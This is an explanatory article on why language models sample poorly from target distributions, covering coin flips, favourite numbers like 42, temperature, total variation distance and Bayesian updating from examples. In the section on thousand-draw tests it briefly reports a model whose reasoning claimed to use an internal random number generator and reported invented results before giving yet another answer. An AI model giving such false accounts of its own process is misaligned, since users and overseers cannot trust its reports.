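# How language models sample when the right answer is random or plural

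## When the right answer is a probability distribution

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by repeated random draws. This randomness hardly matters for most questions. A good model asked for the capital of France answers Paris nearly every time. But some requests have no single right answer, and a model handles them well only if its answers over many runs come out in the right proportions.

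A model's replies to a request can each be acceptable but wrong as a set. Suppose someone asks a model to flip a coin, to pick a random number from 1 to 100, and to answer a poll question as one randomly chosen member of the public, where 55% of the public favour a policy and 45% oppose it. "Heads", "42" and "favour" are all acceptable replies. But if the person sends each request a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, the model should not return a thousand heads, a thousand 42s and a thousand votes in favour.

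The standard of correctness is the target distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the possible answers should appear over many runs. Any answer with a positive target probability is a valid draw, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say*, so the test is how often each one appears. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) noted early on, in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, that a model's individual samples may be fine while their distribution is useless for a task that needs many of them. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, checked validity and probabilities separately by giving two commercial models ten games of chance and random choices, from die rolls to bingo balls. Every reply was valid, but the probabilities behind the replies never matched the theoretical ones. An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect this failure because it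 looks at only one reply per question.

Measuring a model's error requires a target distribution. For a fair coin, the target is 50% heads and 50% tails by definition, and for a poll it comes from survey data. The target for "Pick a number" is less clear, because the request doesn't require every number to be equally likely. Toney-Wails and Wails therefore ran each request twice, once without and once with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

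### From scores to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (the technical name is a logit). A function called softmax turns the scores z into token probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Software outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes new scores for the next position.

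If only two options matter, say heads and tails, the formula shrinks to one line. Let g be the gap between their scores. The higher-scoring option then has probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)).

A gap of zero between the scores for heads and tails gives a fair coin at any temperature. A gap of 1.73 in favor of heads gives 85% heads at T = 1, 70% at T = 2 and 97% at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities but never changes their order, and no finite temperature makes unequal scores produce exactly equal probabilities.

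How much a higher temperature can help depends on the size of the gap between the options' scores. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports gaps of more than 14 in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on requests to sample from a simple distribution. At T = 1, a gap of 14 gives the weaker option less than one draw in a million. At T = 2, the highest value that OpenAI's interface accepts, it gets about one in 1,100. Turning the same gap into a 70/30 split would take a T of about 17. But a single temperature applies to every score, so that setting would also turn a split that was already 70/30 into roughly 51/49, and it would make tokens that don't belong in the answer more likely. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), models often failed to put a number in the required format when the temperature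 was raised as far as 10.

A neural network is deterministic, at least to a good approximation, so the same text yields the same scores. This does not explain bad coin flips, because the sampling software makes the random draw. The network must supply the right probabilities, as Jang and colleagues stress, and a network that put 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails would be a fair coin at T = 1.

The user cares about the probabilities of whole answers, but the software draws individual tokens. Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token. Some models split numbers into digits. To pick uniformly from 1 to 100, such a model must begin with 1 in 12% of cases (for 1, 10 to 19 and 100) and with each digit from 2 to 9 in 11%. After an initial 4, it must either stop or add one of the ten digits, each with probability 1/11.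 The probability of the answer 42 is then 0.11 × 1/11, or 1%. Different strings can also express the same answer, as "Heads", "heads" and "It landed on heads" do. The probability of an answer is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, where each string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's answer distribution by grouping strings in this way.

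### Measuring the distance from the target

The usual measure of error is the total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions p and q over the same answers,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "heads" 85% of the time, which puts its distance from a fair coin at ½(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35. This means 35 of every 100 answers would have to switch from heads to tails to match a fair coin.

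Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin has 1 bit. For the 85% coin, the sum is 0.85 × 0.234 + 0.15 × 2.737, or about 0.61 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are likely. A coin that lands tails 85% of the time also has 0.61 bits, and a model that answered only 7 or 42, each half the time, would have the same 1 bit as a fair coin even though it never picked the other 98 of the 100 possible numbers. We can therefore use entropy to detect answers that are too concentrated, but we need a distance such as TV to check that they follow the right distribution.

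Even a perfect sampler is usually slightly off, because a finite number of draws seldom matches the probabilities exactly. In 200 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from one half by about 0.03 on average, and that difference is the measured TV. This error grows quickly with the number of possible answers. The last column of the table gives the average TV of a perfect sampler, calculated from the binomial distribution.

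| Request | Entropy of the target (bits) | TV if the model always gives the same answer | Average TV of a perfect sampler, 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Roll a fair die | 2.58 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Draw a playing card | 5.70 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Pick a number from 1 to 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Jang and colleagues count a TV above 0.20 as a failure. That threshold is sensible for the targets they apply it to, which have two to five outcomes, but on numbers from 1 to 100 a flawless sampler would fail after 200 draws. It would need about 5,000 draws to reach 0.06. In work on opinion surveys, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) puts the error due solely to using 30 draws at 0.115.

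Arabi and colleagues handle this by reporting excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. The correction works well for comparing two models on one task, but it does not put different tasks on a common scale. After 200 draws, a model that always outputs "heads" has an excess TV of 0.47 and one that always outputs 42 has an excess TV of 0.72, although both have collapsed completely.

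### Three ways to read a model's distribution

Researchers can measure a model's distribution by looking at the token probabilities, drawing many independent answers, or asking the model to write the distribution down. These methods often give different results, and some of the disagreement in the literature arises because researchers measured different things.

Token probabilities can be read directly from one pass through the network, without sampling noise. According to Renda and colleagues, they equal the frequencies of actual answers only if the temperature is 1 and the software makes no other adjustment, such as discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. They are also awkward to use for long answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that reading one distribution over about 300 airports, each with a three-letter code, from token probabilities would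 take 300 to 900 passes.

Commercial services also limit the measurement, since they typically reveal only the most probable tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails had access to the top 20 and put the remaining probability into one category called "other". They expect this to understate the entropy slightly, which is reasonable when a model concentrates on a few answers, but the error would be large for a good sampler. If a model picked uniformly from 1 to 100, with one token per number, the 20 visible tokens would have 1% each and "other" would have 80%, for an apparent entropy of 1.6 bits instead of 6.6.

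Models that reason in writing before they answer cause a different problem. Once a model's reasoning settles on 7, the probability of the token 7 in the final answer is close to 1, even if another run would have settled on 3. Gu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on sampled outputs, and they switch the reasoning off when they read token probabilities.

Independent draws collect one answer per separate call, with no memory of earlier answers. They come closest to what users of a deployed model get, and they include the effects of reasoning, decoding settings and answer format. Their drawback is that rare answers can require thousands of calls. An answer with a target probability of 1% has a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 draws, even if the model samples perfectly.

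Requesting a batch of answers in a single response, as Meister and colleagues did with their sequences of 30, takes fewer calls but is a different task, because each new answer depends on the ones before it. After six heads in a row, the model can write tails to even out the proportions, which it can't do across separate calls. A batch that alternated heads and tails would have a TV of 0 but be entirely predictable. Good proportions within a batch are therefore no evidence that a single call is a fair draw.

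The stated distribution is the set of percentages a model writes when asked for them, such as "heads 50%, tails 50%", and getting it takes only one call. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for single draws from a 70/30 distribution, it gave the same option all 200 times, but it described the distribution correctly when asked to. The prompt contained the target percentages, so the model only had to repeat them. For a poll question whose prompt leaves the percentages out, the model needs knowledge of public opinion to describe the distribution correctly.

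The distribution a model states is also not always more accurate than the one it samples from. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests drawn from behavioural science, finds that most general-purpose models describe human response distributions more accurately than they simulate them, and that models good at one are usually good at the other. But Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second at simulating the distributions and last at describing them. Naming a distribution also appears to be easier than working out its values. Arabi and colleagues report a small model that could nearly always name the type of distribution in the prompt and its parameters for five of six common types, but the probabilities it wrote out were about as wrong as its draws.

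### Chance, ignorance and the training of base models

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world, and more knowledge would not remove it. For example, nobody can know how a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, and it can also make the model's answers vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The correct distribution puts all the probability on one date, so the spread in the answers reflects missing knowledge.

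A poll involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who has the survey results cannot be sure what a randomly chosen respondent will say, but the percentages are facts that a model may or may not have learned. A wide spread of answers is appropriate for a coin flip but a sign of error for someone's birthday, so the spread alone does not show what caused it.

There is a reasonable argument that language models should be good at simulating a coin flip, at least as base models. A base model is what developers make first, and it learns only to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn it into an assistant: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on judgements of which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

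Base training penalises the model by −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model gave to the token x that actually came next. Let p be the distribution of next tokens in the data after a given stretch of text. The average penalty, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data. If heads and tails followed some phrase equally often, a model that gave each 50% would have an average loss of 1 bit per flip. The loss would rise to 1.49 bits if the model gave heads 85%, and to 3.33 bits if it gave heads 99%. If the data contained 60% heads, a model could maximise its accuracy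 by answering heads every time, but its cross-entropy would be lowest when it gave heads a probability of 60%.

In practice, training does not reach the minimum loss. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume only that training finds easy improvements. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple correction. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. Post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated.

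This supports the argument, but calibration is a weaker property than good sampling because it is an average over many questions. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 50%, a model that gives heads a 70% probability for both is perfectly calibrated across the pair but misses each target by a TV of 0.20. Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by asking for a uniform choice among the ten digits. The base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave every digit between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66%.

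The more basic difficulty is that p describes text, so it reflects how people write about coin flips, which may differ from how coins fall. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) discusses the general problem, called reporting bias, that how often people describe an event is not a reliable guide to how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which the news mentions far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. If writers who need a "random" number favour 42, a base model minimises its loss by favouring 42 to the same degree.

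Language models have hardly any records of real coin flips to learn from. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports a search of 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages, that found no genuine sequence of ten or more flips. A further 115,000 documents from a statistics forum yielded 13 sequences, totaling 161 flips. The search did not count single flips in stories or match reports, so it does not show how often coins land heads in written text overall. But textbooks often state that a fair coin lands heads half the time. A model can learn to state the right distribution from them without having seen a representative set of draws from it.

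## Flipping a coin

A coin flip is the simplest sampling test because it has only two answers and everyone agrees that each should come up half the time. A model can still fail it in two ways. When asked for one flip in each of a thousand separate conversations, it may produce the wrong share of heads, which is a marginal fault. When asked for a long series of flips in a single response, it may produce the right share of heads but in an order that makes the next flip predictable, which is a sequential fault.

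In the series HHTTHHTTHHTT, the last two flips always determine the next one, even though the series has six heads and six tails and neighbouring flips differ in 5 of 11 places, close to the half expected from a fair coin. Flips made in separate calls cannot depend on each other in this way. A model that answers heads in 85% of separate calls is biased, but the order of its answers is still random.

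### One flip at a time

Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg tested single flips in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, which first appeared in 2024. They prompted six models with "Flip a coin." and "Flip a fair coin." at least 100 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, answered heads in all 660 flips from temperature 0 to 1. Its successor, Llama 3.1, gave no tails at any temperature. At temperature 1, the share of heads was 90% for GPT-3.5, 89% for GPT-4 and 81% for Qwen 2.5.

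Tails may have been possible despite the 660 heads. At a temperature of 1.5, Llama 3 answered heads 97% of the time. If a single token decides the answer, the two-option formula gives a score gap of 1.5 × ln(0.97/0.03), or about 5.2. At a temperature of 1, this gap gives one tail in about 185 flips, so a modest sample would usually contain none. The flips near temperature 0 add almost no evidence, because any model with unequal scores gives the same answer every time there.

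People have the same bias in a milder form. In earlier psychology experiments that Van Koevering and Kleinberg use for comparison, over 80% of the sequences people invented began with heads. The share was 87% when the instructions mentioned heads first and 67% when they mentioned tails first. The phrase "heads or tails" may partly explain the models' bias, but not all the models responded to word order as people do. Sequences from a small Qwen model began with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 76% to 50%.

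The human figure also describes something different from a model's, because it comes from many people rather than from repeated calls to one system. It could arise if four in five people always started with heads.

Newer models do not all favour heads. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from 2025 and 2026 to simulate a fair coin toss in four languages. They made 50 separate calls for each model in each language, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of whichever side came up more often.

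| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

Fifty flips is a small sample, but a fair coin lands on one side more than 64% of the time in only about 3% of such sets. Chance would therefore produce about one such result among the 28 in the table, which contains 21. The other seven are compatible with a fair coin, but no model produced four of them, and GPT-5.1 went from an almost even split in Chinese to 98% on one side in Spanish.

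The favoured side also varies by model and language. In English, GPT-5.1 and Gemini leaned towards heads, while Grok, Kimi and Qwen leaned towards tails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails almost without exception in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. A coin's fairness does not depend on the language of the request, so these models are evidently not applying one general rule for fair coins. Reasoning may only change which side a model favours. In *japancolorado's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a user's few informal tries with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek gave heads without extended reasoning and tails with it.

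### Many flips in one response

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also asked for 20 flips at a time and analysed overlapping stretches of eight. Most models produced close to four heads per stretch, with fewer lopsided stretches than a fair coin would produce.

GPT-4's token probabilities show how this happens. With no flips so far, the probability of heads was nearly 1. After one head it was 0.001, and after one tail it was 0.996. Sampling from such probabilities adds almost no randomness. These near-certain choices make the first flip badly biased but keep the series as a whole balanced.

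A fair coin switches sides an average of 3.5 times in eight flips. People switch about 60% of the time, which would be 4.2 times in eight flips, and most of the models switched about five times even at high temperatures. The models also avoided long runs of the same side more strongly than people do. Of Llama 3's 655 usable sequences, 638 began with HTHH, which a fair coin produces at the start of one in 16 sequences on average. Llama 3.1 splits text into tokens in the same way but didn't show this pattern, so the cause is more likely training than tokenization.

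Too much switching makes a series predictable. Suppose that each flip differs from the last with probability a. The best forecast gives the other side probability a, and its mean squared error is

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a).

The lowest expected squared error in forecasting a fair coin is 0.25. For someone who switches sides 60% of the time it is 0.24, about the best that earlier research achieved in forecasting human sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a regression that forecast the eighth flip from the previous seven. Its error was 0.149 for Llama 3, about as low as for a coin known to land on one side 82% of the time, but 0.248 for Llama 3.1. GPT-3.5 also looked fairly unpredictable at high temperatures, but this is weak evidence because about four in five of its responses at temperatures of 1 and above contained too few flips to use.

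It is unclear why models switch too often. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because strings of the letters H and T in six large text collections, which come mostly from computer code, show the opposite tendency, with an H following an H 62% to 81% of the time. Models also switched too often when Van Koevering and Kleinberg replaced the coin with random bits or with the assignment of patients to treatment and control groups. They conclude that models have learned a general idea of what a random series looks like. Output format also matters. The smaller Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it separated the letters with spaces but only 38% of the time when it wrote them as one string, so any such general idea does not determine the behaviour by itself.

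Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, found a similar sensitivity to wording. They asked OpenAI models for flips of a weighted coin, stated the probability of tails, and collected 200 sequences of up to 50 flips for each of 13 probabilities. The share of tails in sequences from text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, roughly followed the stated value, but it varied too little between sequences, and the longest runs were too short. Most of the output strictly alternated between heads and tails when the prompt gave the probability as exactly 50%, but not when it gave 49% or 51%. A difference of one percentage point should have almost no effect on a coin's flips, so the figure 50% seems to have cued the alternating pattern.

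A simple rule reproduced part of this behaviour. If p is the stated probability of tails, the rule sets the probability that the next flip is tails to

2p − (share of tails in the last five flips),

cut off at 0 and 1. For a fair coin that has just given four tails in five flips, this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, where a real coin would still have 0.5. The rule is a version of the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken expectation that a coin will make up for a recent imbalance. It came closer to the model's sequences than independent flips did, although the model also repeated some long stretches more often than the rule predicts.

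Sequential faults are common in more recent work too. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open models for random series of two symbols, which could be 0 and 1 or two arbitrary words. The probabilities of the two symbols were generally within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, the model strongly favoured one symbol before the software made its draw. Series of 0s and 1s passed an average of 74% of a standard set of randomness tests, against 46% for other pairs, perhaps because binary strings are common in training text. The patterns that remained were so distinctive that a classifier given 32 responses identified the right combination of model and settings, out of 237, 77% of the time.

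### When a series stops looking random

The models in these tests had to invent a series. A related question is what they do when the prompt supplies one. People find TTHTHHTH more random than HTTTTTTT, although a fair coin produces each with probability 1/256. The judgement makes sense as an inference about how each series was produced, because a short rule ("one head, then tails") could have produced the second, while the first has no comparably short description.

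Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 models series of coin flips that repeated a pattern, such as HTT, and varied the length of the series. In one task, the model judged whether the source was random. In another, it continued the series, and the researchers added up the probabilities of all continuations that fitted the pattern. When the prompt contained few flips, the models treated the series as random. Beyond a certain length, which depended on the pattern, text-davinci-003 switched quickly to judging the series non-random, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct switched quickly to continuing the pattern with near certainty.

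Bayes' rule predicts a switch of this kind. A fair coin gives any particular series of n flips a probability of 1/2ⁿ, while a source that always repeats HTT from the start gives the matching series a probability of 1. If the odds before any flips are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the coin, the probability of the repeating source is 32/(32 + 1,000), or 3%, after five matching flips, 51% after ten and 97% after 15.

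Bigelow and colleagues take the sharpness of the models' switch as evidence that a model settles on the most probable explanation instead of averaging over several. The calculation weakens that inference, because it averages over both explanations throughout and the probability of the pattern still rises from 3% to 97% within ten flips. Whichever process is responsible, the experiments show that evidence for a pattern can make a model switch from random-looking output to repetition.

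Some of these results are also dated. Text-davinci-003, the main model in Bigelow and colleagues' study, was no longer publicly accessible by January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those tests. They found similar random-looking sequences in open models with more than 50 billion parameters, including Llama 2. Van Koevering and Kleinberg used June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone with the hardware can still run the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

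### Learning a coin's bias from examples

A prompt can specify a biased coin by stating the bias or by showing example flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on base and post-trained versions of small open models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly and averaged them over 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails before any flips were shown.

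Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to help the base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever percentage of heads was stated. A model stuck at 70% looks accurate if the stated bias is 70%, but has a TV of 0.5 if it is 20%. The post-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%, which requires no randomness. Example flips helped more than the stated percentage. Three flips reduced the error substantially, but a hundred did not eliminate it.

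Bayes' rule determines how far the examples should move the estimate. If the starting belief about the coin's probability of heads is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, its mean is α/(α + β). After k heads in n flips, the parameters become α + k and β + n − k. A starting belief of Beta(7, 3) has a mean of 70% heads and carries as much weight as ten earlier flips. If the prompt then shows two heads and eight tails, the belief becomes Beta(9, 11), with a mean of 45%. After 20 heads and 80 tails, it is Beta(27, 83), with a mean of 24.5%. A learner that starts with a bias towards heads can therefore overestimate the probability of heads for a while even if it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

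Gupta and colleagues argue that language models mostly start with a poor belief but update it soundly. To test the updating, they showed each model 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that lands heads 25% of the time. The ordinary rule did not fit the models' probabilities. A rule with forgetting fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. It multiplies α and β by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so γ = 1 is the ordinary rule and smaller values give old flips less weight.

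The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so calling the models "Bayesian" is generous. After many flips, each new head changes the rule's estimate from p to γp + (1 − γ). For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88, so a head would raise an estimate of 20% to 30%. For the post-trained version, γ was 0.47, and the same head would raise the estimate to 63%. In the worked example, one more head after 100 flips raises the ordinary estimate only from 24.5% to 25.2%. Some forgetting is sensible when the coin may change, as it did in this experiment, but an estimate that depends so heavily on the latest flip is nearly useless for a coin with a fixed bias. Gupta and colleagues suggest that post-training generally shortens the memory, but their table has only three pairs of base and post-trained models, and in one of them, Mistral 7B, γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

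Larger models distinguish more clearly between coins with different biases, but they can also overestimate the bias. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips one at a time, with running totals, and compared their probability of heads with the Bayesian estimate from a neutral starting belief. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. When the flips came ten per message instead of one, the average error of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 26 percentage points to 15.

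The overshooting is hard to interpret because the prompt asked the models to "Predict the next flip." Samanta and colleagues treat it as an error in updating, but a model with a perfect estimate of the bias could produce the same result by choosing the more likely side, which maximizes its accuracy.

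## Drawing random numbers

Random numbers are a harder test than coin flips because a model must spread its probability over more answers. Renda and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests in 2023. They used four sizes of LLaMA, a family of open base models from Meta, and Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt began a list of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and included up to ten real examples. The researchers then either read the model's probability for every possible next number or had the model add ten numbers to the list, and repeated this ten times.

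The researchers grouped the numbers by their first decimal, which gives ten equally likely bins, and compared each model's error with the average error of a randomly chosen distribution, a TV of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Only LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-65B had errors below 10% of this baseline, and only when the researchers read the probabilities directly and the prompt contained at least one example. Alpaca produced valid numbers more often than the LLaMA model of the same size, but its distribution was further from uniform. On a harder task, sampling sentences from a small grammar with stated word probabilities, all the models struggled to beat the baseline.

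The extended lists did worse than the direct readings, but the comparison was unfair because only the lists had sampling noise. Each trial yielded only 100 listed numbers, and even 100 draws from a perfect sampler over ten bins have an average TV of about 0.12, a third of the baseline.

It is also unclear what the models learned from the examples. In one variant, the prompt described a list of bits as 75% zeros, but the examples were mostly ones. The error was only slightly higher than with correct examples, and it still fell as the number of examples grew. Renda and colleagues take this to mean that the models did not learn the distribution from the examples. In later coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, however, example flips strongly shifted the probabilities, which suggests that models can learn a distribution from examples.

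### Favourite numbers

Jang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for random answers, making 200 separate calls for each type of answer. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. It picked 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and G in 47% of calls for a letter of the alphabet. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

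TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers, so the difference for any one set is a lower limit on the TV. The number 42 had a share of 78% instead of 1%, so the TV was at least 0.77. The numbers that never came up give a higher lower limit. Only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared, so the other 85 had a combined share of zero instead of 85%, and the measured TV was at least 0.85. A perfect sampler's would average 0.27.

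Gu and colleagues found the same preference for 7 and 42 in other models and think these numbers are probably especially common in the training data. In GPT-4o, forbidding the favourite number shifted the preference to another. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it never did so in 200 calls, but it picked 37 in 52% of them. The TV from a uniform choice among the remaining 99 numbers was 0.85, so the error was about as large as before. When told not to pick 7, the model picked 3 in 71% of calls.

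Jang and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 request on five other models. The last column of the table gives the combined target probability of the numbers that never appeared, which is a lower limit on the measured TV.

| Model | Favourite | Share of calls | Numbers that appeared | TV at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.99 |
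| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.82 |
| Perfect sampler (average) | none | – | 87 | 0.13 |

All six models fail a test of uniformity, but to very different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number 200 times, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common number came up in only one call in nine. GPT-5.4 would therefore be much more useful than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to someone who needed one unpredictable number. Developers have since released successors to all six models, so the table does not show how the latest ones pick numbers.

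### Stated probabilities

When asked for a random number, a model must infer that every number should be equally likely. Jang and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the probabilities, and GPT-4o did even worse. Told to output 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded numbers but answered 1 in all 200 calls.

The percentages affected GPT-4o's answer. Its single answer to the 70/30 request was always the 70% option, even after the researchers swapped the percentages of the two options. Adding the 70/30 instruction also widened the gap between the scores of the top two options from 6.5 to 14.75. The model apparently used the percentages to pick the likeliest answer, which would be the right strategy if the task were to guess the outcome of a draw.

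The other five models again had uneven results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call for five of the six targets that required randomness. GPT-5.4 was fairly close on the 70/30 target, giving the likelier option in 77% of calls, but it gave one number 46% of the time when asked for a uniform choice from 1 to 5.

### Tests with a thousand draws

Gu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models and several sizes of Qwen3 for a digit from 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They collected 1,024 independent draws per request, mostly with reasoning switched on.

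They checked the digits with a chi-square test, which compares the observed count O of each digit with its expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

For the decimals and Gaussian numbers they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of draws below each possible value with the share expected under the target distribution and finds the largest difference. Both tests yield a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would produce a deviation at least as large. The largest p-value for the four main models on the three requests was about 10⁻⁴², from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the Gaussian.

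A p-value depends on the number of draws as well as the size of the error, so even a small error can produce a tiny p-value. With 1,024 draws, the chi-square test at the usual 5% level would typically reject a model that gave one digit 13% of the time and split the rest evenly, a TV of 0.03. But these models were much further off. Gemini 3.0 Pro's p-value for the digits was below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which requires a chi-square value above 1,400, the value a model would reach if it gave one digit about 45% of the time and split the rest evenly.

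Reasoning did not remove the bias. The models often described the target distribution correctly in their reasoning, then picked a number without using any random process. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a plan to use an internal random number generator, a supposed result of 7, and then a report that the generator had produced 3. The final answer was 8. Switching reasoning off did not help either. Without it, Qwen3-8B always answered 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

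Some of the bias depends on an option's position in the prompt. When the options were left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, the models favoured "up". When Gu and colleagues moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models favoured "left" and "right". The models favoured the third option in both orders but the fourth only in the second, which suggests that the words matter too. Researchers who measure a preference for "up" may learn little about the word itself unless they also vary the order.

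### Why temperature does not repair the error

Raising the temperature spreads out a model's probabilities, but it did not make samples match the target distributions in experiments by Gu and colleagues. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and also varied top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens before the draw, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The p-values for uniform choices stayed close to zero throughout, and the highest p-value for a Gaussian was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8.

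Top-k and top-p could hardly have helped, because they remove options and redistribute their probability among the rest, which can only concentrate the distribution further. Switching them off at best restores the network's own probabilities.

Temperature does spread the probability out, but the setting needed differs from request to request. Solving the two-option formula for the temperature gives

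T = g / ln(p₁/p₂),

where g is again the score gap and p₁ and p₂ are the target probabilities. The table applies the formula to the gaps that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o, on the assumption that the two top-scoring options are the two with the largest targets.

| Stated target | Gap between the top two scores | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 | 7 |
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 | 17 |
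| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | more than 16 | more than 55 |
| 50%, 50% | 9.21 | no finite value |

Even the lowest of these is far above OpenAI's maximum of 2. To choose the right temperature, a user would also need to know the gap in advance, and anyone who knew both the gap and the target could make the draw without the model.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the options, so adjusting it cannot fix some errors. If the target is 30% A and 70% B but the network gives A the higher score, A will come up more than half the time at any temperature.

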